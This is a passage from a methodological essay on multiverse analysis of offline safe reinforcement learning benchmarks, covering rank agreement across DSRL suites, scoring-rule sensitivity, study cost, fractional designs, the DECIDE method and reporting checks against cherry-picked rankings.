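Seven algorithms make 21 pairs. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym order five of them differently: CPQ with COptiDICE, BEAR-Lag with each of CPQ, BC-All and BCQ-Lag, and BC-All with BCQ-Lag. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. Safety-Gymnasium and MetaDrive order ten pairs differently, so τ is (11 − 10)/21 = 0.05. Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive order nine differently, which gives (12 − 9)/21 = 0.14.

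With only seven algorithms, even 0.52 is weak evidence that the suites agree. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 343 would agree with a given order at least that well, so a random order would do so 6.8% of the time. The difference between 0.05 and 0.14 is not meaningful, because it depends on the order of two nearly tied algorithms. In MetaDrive, BCQ-Lag's average cost is 2.053 and BC-All's is 2.060, and swapping their ranks would swap the two values of τ.

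Ranking by cost alone also exaggerates the disagreement, because it puts the algorithms that barely drive at the top of the MetaDrive column. Under the rule that puts safe agents first, the MetaDrive order becomes CDT, BC-Safe, BEAR-Lag, CPQ, BCQ-Lag, BC-All, COptiDICE. The other two orders stay the same, since each has only one safe algorithm. τ between MetaDrive and Safety-Gymnasium then rises from 0.05 to 0.43, and τ between MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym rises from 0.14 to 0.33.

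### A table of 205 specifications

These choices can be combined in one multiverse with five scoring rules: the baseline, the baseline with a limit of 1.1, the baseline with its limit of 1 applied to the median cost instead of the average, and the two counts. The median is the middle cost when tasks are sorted by cost, so one extreme task hardly affects it. Ties on either count go to the algorithm with the higher average reward.

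Each rule applies to each full suite and to every selection that leaves out one task. This gives 22 selections for Safety-Gymnasium, nine for Bullet-Safety-Gym and ten for MetaDrive. Applying five rules to these 41 selections gives 205 specifications. The table shows how many each algorithm wins.

| Scoring rule | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, average cost at most 1 | BC-Safe 21, CDT 1 | BC-Safe 8, CDT 1 | CDT 10 |
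| Highest reward, average cost at most 1.1 | CDT 20, BC-Safe 2 | CDT 9 | CDT 10 |
| Highest reward, median cost at most 1 | BC-Safe 22 | CDT 9 | CDT 10 |
| Most safe tasks | BC-Safe 22 | BC-Safe 7, CDT 2 | BEAR-Lag 9, BC-Safe 1 |
| Most tasks as the best safe algorithm | BC-Safe 16, CDT 6 | CDT 9 | CDT 10 |
| Winner share over all rules | BC-Safe 75%, CDT 25% | CDT 67%, BC-Safe 33% | CDT 80%, BEAR-Lag 18%, BC-Safe 2% |

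Under the median rule, CDT fails in Safety-Gymnasium but passes in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Its median cost in Safety-Gymnasium is 1.12, so its failure there doesn't depend on a few extreme tasks. In Bullet-Safety-Gym its median is 0.97, and its average exceeds 1 mainly because of AntCircle.

The scoring rule affects which method wins more than any single task does. Leaving out one task changes the winner in 13 of 190 cases. Keeping all the tasks but replacing the baseline rule with one of the other four changes the winner in 5 of 12 cases.

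CDT's average cost is the most informative number to plot as a specification curve here, because most of the reversals under the baseline rule depend on it. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 41 task selections range from 0.60 to 1.11. The ten MetaDrive selections come first, all below 0.9. Bullet-Safety-Gym without AntCircle (0.93) and Safety-Gymnasium without CarCircle2 (0.98) follow. The next 27 selections, all from the two robot suites, lie between 1.02 and 1.09. The last two are Safety-Gymnasium without Walker2d and without HalfCheetah, both at about 1.11.

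In the lower panel of such a plot, the marks for MetaDrive would all be on the left, while those for the other two suites would overlap on the right. The tolerance has such a large effect because the plot has a long, nearly flat stretch just above 1. With a cutoff of 1, 29 of the 41 selections count as unsafe, but with a cutoff of 1.1, only two do.

Adding up the columns would be misleading because the winner depends on the suite. BC-Safe wins most of the Safety-Gymnasium specifications and CDT wins most of the others, yet their totals over all 205 specifications are nearly equal, at 99 for BC-Safe and 97 for CDT. Safety-Gymnasium supplies more than half of the specifications only because it has more tasks. The suites also test different kinds of problem. One has long episodes with random layouts, another has short and largely predictable episodes, and the third has rule-based drivers in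 traffic. A researcher who uses only one suite, as in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses Bullet-Safety-Gym, is therefore also choosing which kind of problem to study.

The five rules are also not fully interchangeable. One ranks by the count of safe tasks and uses reward only to break ties, so it suits someone who cares only about compliance. The winner shares therefore depend on which rules are included, even within one suite.

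### What retraining would change

All 205 specifications score the same trained policies. They can't show how another density filter or data mixture would affect the ranking, since that requires retraining on the changed data. They also ignore the uncertainty in each published average.

Liu and colleagues report a cost of 1.78 for CDT on AntCircle, with a standard deviation of 4.33. If that describes variation between three seeds, this task alone contributes a standard error of 0.31 to the suite average. If it describes variation across 180 independent episodes, the contribution is 0.04. CDT's average cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym exceeds the limit by 0.036, which is less than either standard error, so it is uncertain whether CDT meets the limit.

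Bai and colleagues' rerun of CDT gives a more direct check. They retrained it with the DSRL team's code and recommended settings, and scored it at the same three thresholds. The table compares the results on the tasks they used. The winners were chosen by applying the baseline rule to DSRL's seven algorithms, with only CDT's scores replaced.

| Suite | CDT in DSRL: reward, cost | CDT in the rerun: reward, cost | Winner with DSRL's CDT | Winner with the rerun |
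|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium without Button tasks | 0.58, 0.93 | 0.55, 1.09 | CDT | BC-Safe |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.61, 0.77 | BC-Safe | CDT |
| MetaDrive | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.95 | CDT | CDT |

Retraining CDT changed the winner in two of the three suites, with CDT taking first place from BC-Safe in one and losing it to BC-Safe in the other. CDT's average cost moved by 0.14 to 0.26, several times the margins of 0.04 and 0.06 that decide the baseline result. Its cost changed more on some individual tasks, rising from 0.65 to 1.69 on PointPush2 and falling from 0.96 to 0.30 on SwimmerVelocity. Some of this may come from different target rewards or training details, not only from seeds. Either way, DSRL's table alone isn't enough to tell whether CDT or BC-Safe should rank first in the two robot suites under the baseline rule. CDT's win in MetaDrive is more secure,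 though the rerun brought its cost close to the limit.

The choice of tasks may also affect Bai and colleagues' main result. Their method, RCDT, adds a cost penalty and a preference for rewarding, low-cost trajectories to CDT. Its average cost is 0.95 on the 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, so it wins there by the baseline rule. To keep its average within the limit across all 21 tasks, RCDT could average at most 1.23 on the four missing Button tasks, where DSRL's CDT averaged 1.61. RCDT might manage that, since its costs are generally lower than CDT's, but it would have to be run on those four tasks to find out.

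## Designing, reporting and judging a multiverse

Testing filters and mixtures takes a lot of compute because it requires rebuilding the datasets and retraining every algorithm on each of them. Most ways of reducing that compute hide some of the effects the study is meant to measure.

### The steps of a full study

1. Write down the question that the ranking should answer, including the kind of data, the cost threshold and the scoring rule. "Which algorithm earns the most reward within a cost of 20, given data that cover the cost-reward plot evenly?" is specific enough to rule options in or out.
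2. List the choices and the options for each.
3. Register the list and the planned analysis.
4. Record one large pool of unfiltered trajectories, and label each with its source policy, training threshold and noise level.
5. Build every dataset from that pool, all of the same size. Make five versions of each with different random draws, and train one seed on each version. The variation between seeds then includes the luck of the draw, with no extra training.
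6. Tune every algorithm equally, train it on every dataset and save the policies.
7. Run the policies in the simulator and save the reward and cost of every episode, so that anyone can apply a new scoring rule later.
8. Calculate the rankings and find out which choices change them.

The second step needs the most judgement. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that options can be reasonable separately but not together. For example, a strict cap on cost might remove so many high-cost trajectories that too few remain for a mostly unsafe mixture. Order can also matter, because thinning the data before mixing them gives a different dataset from mixing first. A study therefore has to fix the order or treat it as another choice.

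Short and colleagues call an option defensible if reviewers would accept it as the only one used in a study. This standard is looser than the equivalence that Del Giudice and Gangestad ask for, and it suits some aims better. For instance, a study of why published safety rankings disagree should include every threshold and scoring rule that papers have used.

### Registering the list

*The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* (Short, Inceler and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a free web application for the second and third steps. The user enters every option considered, marks each as defensible or not, and can add a reason. SMART then generates all the combinations, and the user deletes those that make no sense. The exported record includes the rejected options, so a reader can tell whether the researchers overlooked a missing option or ruled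 it out.

SMART also counts how often each option appears in the final set. Deleting combinations can leave one mixture in twice as many specifications as another, which would give the first more weight in any summary. The tool suits multiverses of up to about a hundred specifications.

Registration works best before any results exist, as with datasets that have not yet been built. DSRL's scores are public, so someone who registers a reanalysis of them may already know which options favour which algorithm.

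### What the study costs

Suppose the study has three density settings, three mixtures and two outlier rules (keep every trajectory, or drop those above a cost cap). These make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 datasets per task. With seven algorithms, ten tasks and five seeds, the number of training runs is

$$18\times 7\times 10\times 5=6{,}300$$

Each algorithm accounts for 900 of these runs. With three cost thresholds, BC-All and CDT still need only 900 runs each, while the other five algorithms need 900 runs for each threshold. The total is 2 × 900 + 5 × 3 × 900 = 15,300 runs. If each run took an hour on one graphics processor, eight processors would need about 80 days. Trying 25 settings for every algorithm on every dataset would add 31,500 runs, even at a single threshold.

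The table shows some cheaper plans, without tuning.

| Plan | Training runs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain for each threshold where necessary | 15,300 | Nothing within the listed options |
| Train at one threshold, score at all three | 6,300 | How algorithms adapt to the threshold |
| As above, with half of the 18 datasets | 3,150 | Interactions between data choices |
| Screen on two tasks with two seeds, then drop the outlier rule if it seems harmless | 504 + 3,150 | Effects that occur only on the other eight tasks |

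Reusing trained policies is the safest way to save compute when a choice affects only scoring, such as how to average over tasks. It is less safe when the choice is the threshold, because a policy trained for a threshold of 40 may look bad at 20 even though the same algorithm would have done well if trained for 20.

Screening works if the chosen tasks resemble the rest. A cost cap has no effect on a task where no trajectory exceeds it, so screening on two such tasks would make the outlier rule look harmless everywhere. The screening tasks should therefore differ in cost range and episode length. With two seeds, screening can also miss a moderate effect, so it makes sense to drop a choice only if its estimated effect is small and fairly precise.

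### Fractional designs and interactions

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the combinations of options. The invented example below has two options for each of three choices. It shows algorithm A's lead over algorithm B in normalized reward, and a negative number means B is ahead.

| Density filter | Mixture | Lead with outliers kept | Lead with outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
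| Weak | Mostly safe | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Weak | Mostly unsafe | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Strong | Mostly safe | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Strong | Mostly unsafe | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Removing outliers always raises A's lead by 0.04. Changing the density filter always moves the lead by 0.05, but the direction depends on the mixture.

A half fraction uses four of the eight datasets for training. One standard choice removes outliers in the first and last rows and keeps them in the middle two, which gives leads of 0.06, −0.03, −0.03 and 0.06. Although each option appears twice, the outlier rule seems to change the lead by 0.09, more than twice its real effect, and the density filter and mixture seem to have no effect. In the other half fraction, the leads are 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so removing outliers seems to lower A's lead slightly, and A wins on all four datasets.

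Both halves mislead because they confound the outlier rule with the interaction between filter and mixture. Fractional designs work well when interactions are small, but in a multiverse of datasets, the size of the interactions is one of the things the analyst wants to find out. A reasonable compromise is to run a fraction of the design on all ten tasks and the full design on two or three.

Random sampling avoids this systematic confounding but leaves few clean comparisons. If an analyst draws nine of the 18 datasets at random, the sample will on average include both datasets from only about two of the nine pairs that differ solely in the outlier rule. A statistical model can fill the gaps, but only if it describes the multiverse well.

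### Finding the decisive choices with DECIDE

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, introduce DECIDE, a method that measures each choice's influence directly from the results. It compares specifications that differ in one choice and agree on everything else. With the usual settings, it calculates two numbers for each choice:

$$T=\operatorname*{mean}_{b}\Big[\operatorname*{var}_{c} f(c,b)\Big],\qquad M=\operatorname*{var}_{c}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{b} f(c,b)\Big]$$

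Here c is the option taken for the choice being assessed, b is the combination of all the other choices, and f is the result. The total importance T measures how much the result varies when only this choice changes. The main importance M averages the result over the other choices first, so it misses effects that cancel out. The difference between T and M measures the interactions between this choice and the others.

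In the table above, the density filter has a higher total importance than the outlier rule (T = 0.000625 versus 0.0004) but zero main importance (M = 0 versus 0.0004). Rewolinski and colleagues built the same pattern into a toy example and tried the usual alternatives, which fit a model to the results and interpret it. Linear regression and four scores derived from random forests all gave the highest importance to the wrong choice.

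Real multiverses contain such interactions too. In the hurricane study, the choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage ranks third of seven by total importance (1.035) but last by main importance (0.001), so an analyst who looked only at average effects would have dismissed it. The choice of how to measure a name's femininity, which was central to the original claim, ranks last by total importance.

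Rewolinski and colleagues also fixed one choice at a time and checked whether the others kept their order of importance. On the hurricane data, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for DECIDE's total importance and 0.69 for regression. The best random-forest score was 0.85, nearly the same as DECIDE's. This test, too, measures whether the order is stable, not whether it is correct.

DECIDE needs some adaptation for a benchmark. One algorithm's lead over another works better as f than a score does, because a score can change without changing the ranking. An analyst can also count how often a choice changes the winner. In the invented example, each of the three choices changes the winner in two of its four comparisons, so all three matter equally by that measure.

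Training noise also matters, because DECIDE treats each result as exact. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. With ten tasks and five seeds, one algorithm's lead over another has a standard error of 0.02. A choice with no effect would then have an average total importance of about 0.0002 if it has two options and 0.00027 if it has three. These values are not far below the outlier rule's 0.0004, and the noise makes choices with more options look more important.

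Rerunning specifications unchanged gives a baseline for noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did this for a language-model judge that compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The study tested all eight combinations of three two-way choices about the judge's instructions and ran each at least twice. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, while repeating the original instructions changed it on 21.2%. The 26.9% is only 6.7 percentage points above the average for reruns of the original and new instructions. On a leaderboard of 28 models, three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th.

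### Objections and replies

Critics of multiverse analysis point out that researchers still have to choose which options to include. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) gives the example of two research teams who used specification curves to run hundreds of analyses on the same surveys of teenagers and still disagreed. One team concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with well-being. The other doubted some of the first team's decisions and found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media.

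One reply is to let more people write the list of options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) is a tutorial on collecting options from many researchers. For a safe-learning benchmark, the developers of all seven algorithms could each propose options, so that no single team controls the list. This helps with bias towards one method, but not with habits that the whole field shares. If everyone uses thresholds of 20 to 80, they may never propose a threshold of 2. Critics can still add an option and rerun the analysis if the list is published.

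Another objection is that unreasonable specifications can make any result look fragile. Rohrer and colleagues describe a set of political-science multiverses whose results varied widely. A critic, Katrin Auspurg, reanalysed them after specifying a precise question and found that many of the models made no sense for that question and had produced much of the variation. In safe learning, including datasets with almost no safe trajectories would have a similar effect.

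The natural way to avoid mixing different questions is to state the question first. Reporting the ranking with and without each disputed option then shows whether the dispute matters. Rohrer and colleagues also note that mixed questions are less of a problem when the aim is to criticise a literature, because researchers do switch between questions, sometimes without noticing.

An algorithm's winner share is the fraction of specifications in which it ranks first, not the probability that it is best. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this confusion as an "illusion of probability". They also describe a stricter reading, from a survey of multiverse reports, in which any result from a justified specification counts as possible, however rare.

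That reading seems too strict for noisy training runs. If A's true lead is 0.02 on each of the 18 datasets, with a standard error of 0.02, B would still come out ahead on about three of them by chance. A better test is whether there are more reversals than reruns alone would produce, and whether the reversals share an option. Three reversals scattered over the grid probably mean little, but if all three involve the strongest density filter and the mostly unsafe mixture, the runs are worth repeating with new seeds.

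Finally, averaging a choice's effect across specifications can hide a large loss that occurs in only a few of them. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed an example with 12 two-way choices and 4,096 specifications. One choice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, but only when six others all take particular values, so the loss occurs in 32 specifications. This choice ranks last of the 12 by average importance, but first when DECIDE uses the largest change instead. The six other choices each improve accuracy slightly in most cases, so a developer would have good reasons to select the combination that allows the loss.

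This matters for safety because a rare combination that makes a policy dangerous may be more important than a common one that slightly reduces reward. A report should therefore give both the average and the largest effect of each choice. The largest effect is more sensitive to noise, so it should also be confirmed with new seeds. Sampling makes rare failures harder to find, since a random sample of 100 of the 4,096 specifications would miss all 32 failures about 45% of the time.

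Rohrer and colleagues conclude that the multiverse is a valuable tool as long as nobody takes it too seriously. They see it as more reliable for showing that an analysis could have gone differently than for establishing the right answer. Likewise, a benchmark multiverse can show that a claimed winner depends on a filter setting, but not which setting suits a particular robot.

### Using the grid to pick a winner

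A multiverse also gives developers many ways to get a result they prefer. If seven equally good algorithms were ranked independently on 18 datasets, any given algorithm would have a 94% chance of coming first on at least one. Shared data and seeds lower that figure, but a developer who can choose which one dataset to publish still has a large advantage.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) shows how this works for language models. It tested 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, under 26 reasonable configurations. The configurations differed in the order of the options, the prompt format, and whether the program read the model's written answer or picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Four models ranked first under at least one configuration, including Mixtral 8x7B, which ranked 11th under the standard one.

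The margins make this less alarming. Two models together won 24 of the 26 configurations, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won one configuration each, by one question and three questions. All four developers could have claimed first place, but a reader who saw the margins would have dismissed two of those claims.

Changing the tasks can also move a model to first place. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks whose test data a developer would have to train on for a model to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task's data puts the model first on that task. The table shows the median across all models on each leaderboard.

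| Way of combining tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The win rate, which averages the share of rivals beaten on each task, is much harder to manipulate than an ordinary average, probably because a huge gain on one task can offset poor scores elsewhere in an average but counts only as one first place in a win rate. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding an optimal set of tasks for manipulating the ranking is NP-hard under the win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. They caution that a developer may still find an effective set on a particular leaderboard.

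These numbers concern training on test data and don't show how many tasks someone would have to drop to change the winner. In DSRL, leaving out a single task, CarCircle2, changed the winner in Safety-Gymnasium under the baseline rule. Ranking by win rate would limit the influence of such a task, but it would also ignore how far a policy exceeds the cost limit, which a safety benchmark should report separately.

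Even smaller deletions can change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the top model. Their method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking. The recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss others. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more robust.

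A similar check for safe learning is simple if researchers publish the cost of every episode. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 21 over 60 episodes, with a limit of 20. Removing one episode with a cost of 80 or more would bring the average within the limit and change the verdict to safe. The verdict would then depend on a single episode, though that wouldn't justify removing it.

Searching a grid for a favourable result is also getting easier. In the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) says it is already basically possible to hand a paper to an AI agent and get back a multiverse, and asks what would change if anyone could do this. Rewolinski and colleagues cite *Many AI analysts, one dataset*, by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), as an example of agents working through a multiverse. For offline safe learning, an agent can quickly write the filters and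 scoring code, but the thousands of training runs still cost money. Rescoring finished policies requires no new training runs, so readers should be most suspicious of unusual thresholds, averages and task selections.

A published multiverse may still have been selected for its results, because researchers can withhold one that undermines their claim. A dated registration makes withholding easier to detect.

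### What a report should contain

A report on a benchmark multiverse should include:

- the question, the registered plan and any later changes to it
- every option considered, with the reasons for rejecting some of them
- the size of each dataset, its share of trajectories below each threshold and its mixture of source policies
- the tuning budget and number of seeds for each algorithm
- the reward and cost of every episode, including those from failed runs
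- the winner under each specification, with its lead and the standard error of that lead
- how often each pair of algorithms changes order, compared with unchanged reruns
- the average and largest effect of each choice, with interactions shown separately
- the specifications that the researchers did not run, and how they selected the rest

A specification curve can display most of the results, but readers still have to work out what the pattern means. Short, Breznau and colleagues argue that authors should also explain it in words.

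A reader can judge the report with a few checks:

1. **Timing:** Did the researchers fix the list of options before they saw any rankings?
2. **Missing options:** Do rival papers use a reasonable threshold, filter or scoring rule that the list leaves out?
3. **Margin:** Is the winner's lead larger than the differences between reruns?
4. **Single points of failure:** Does the winner change after removing one task, one option or one extreme episode?
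5. **Interactions:** Did the study run enough complete combinations to detect choices that matter only together?
6. **Relevance:** Does the winner also win under the specifications closest to the reader's own data and cost limit?
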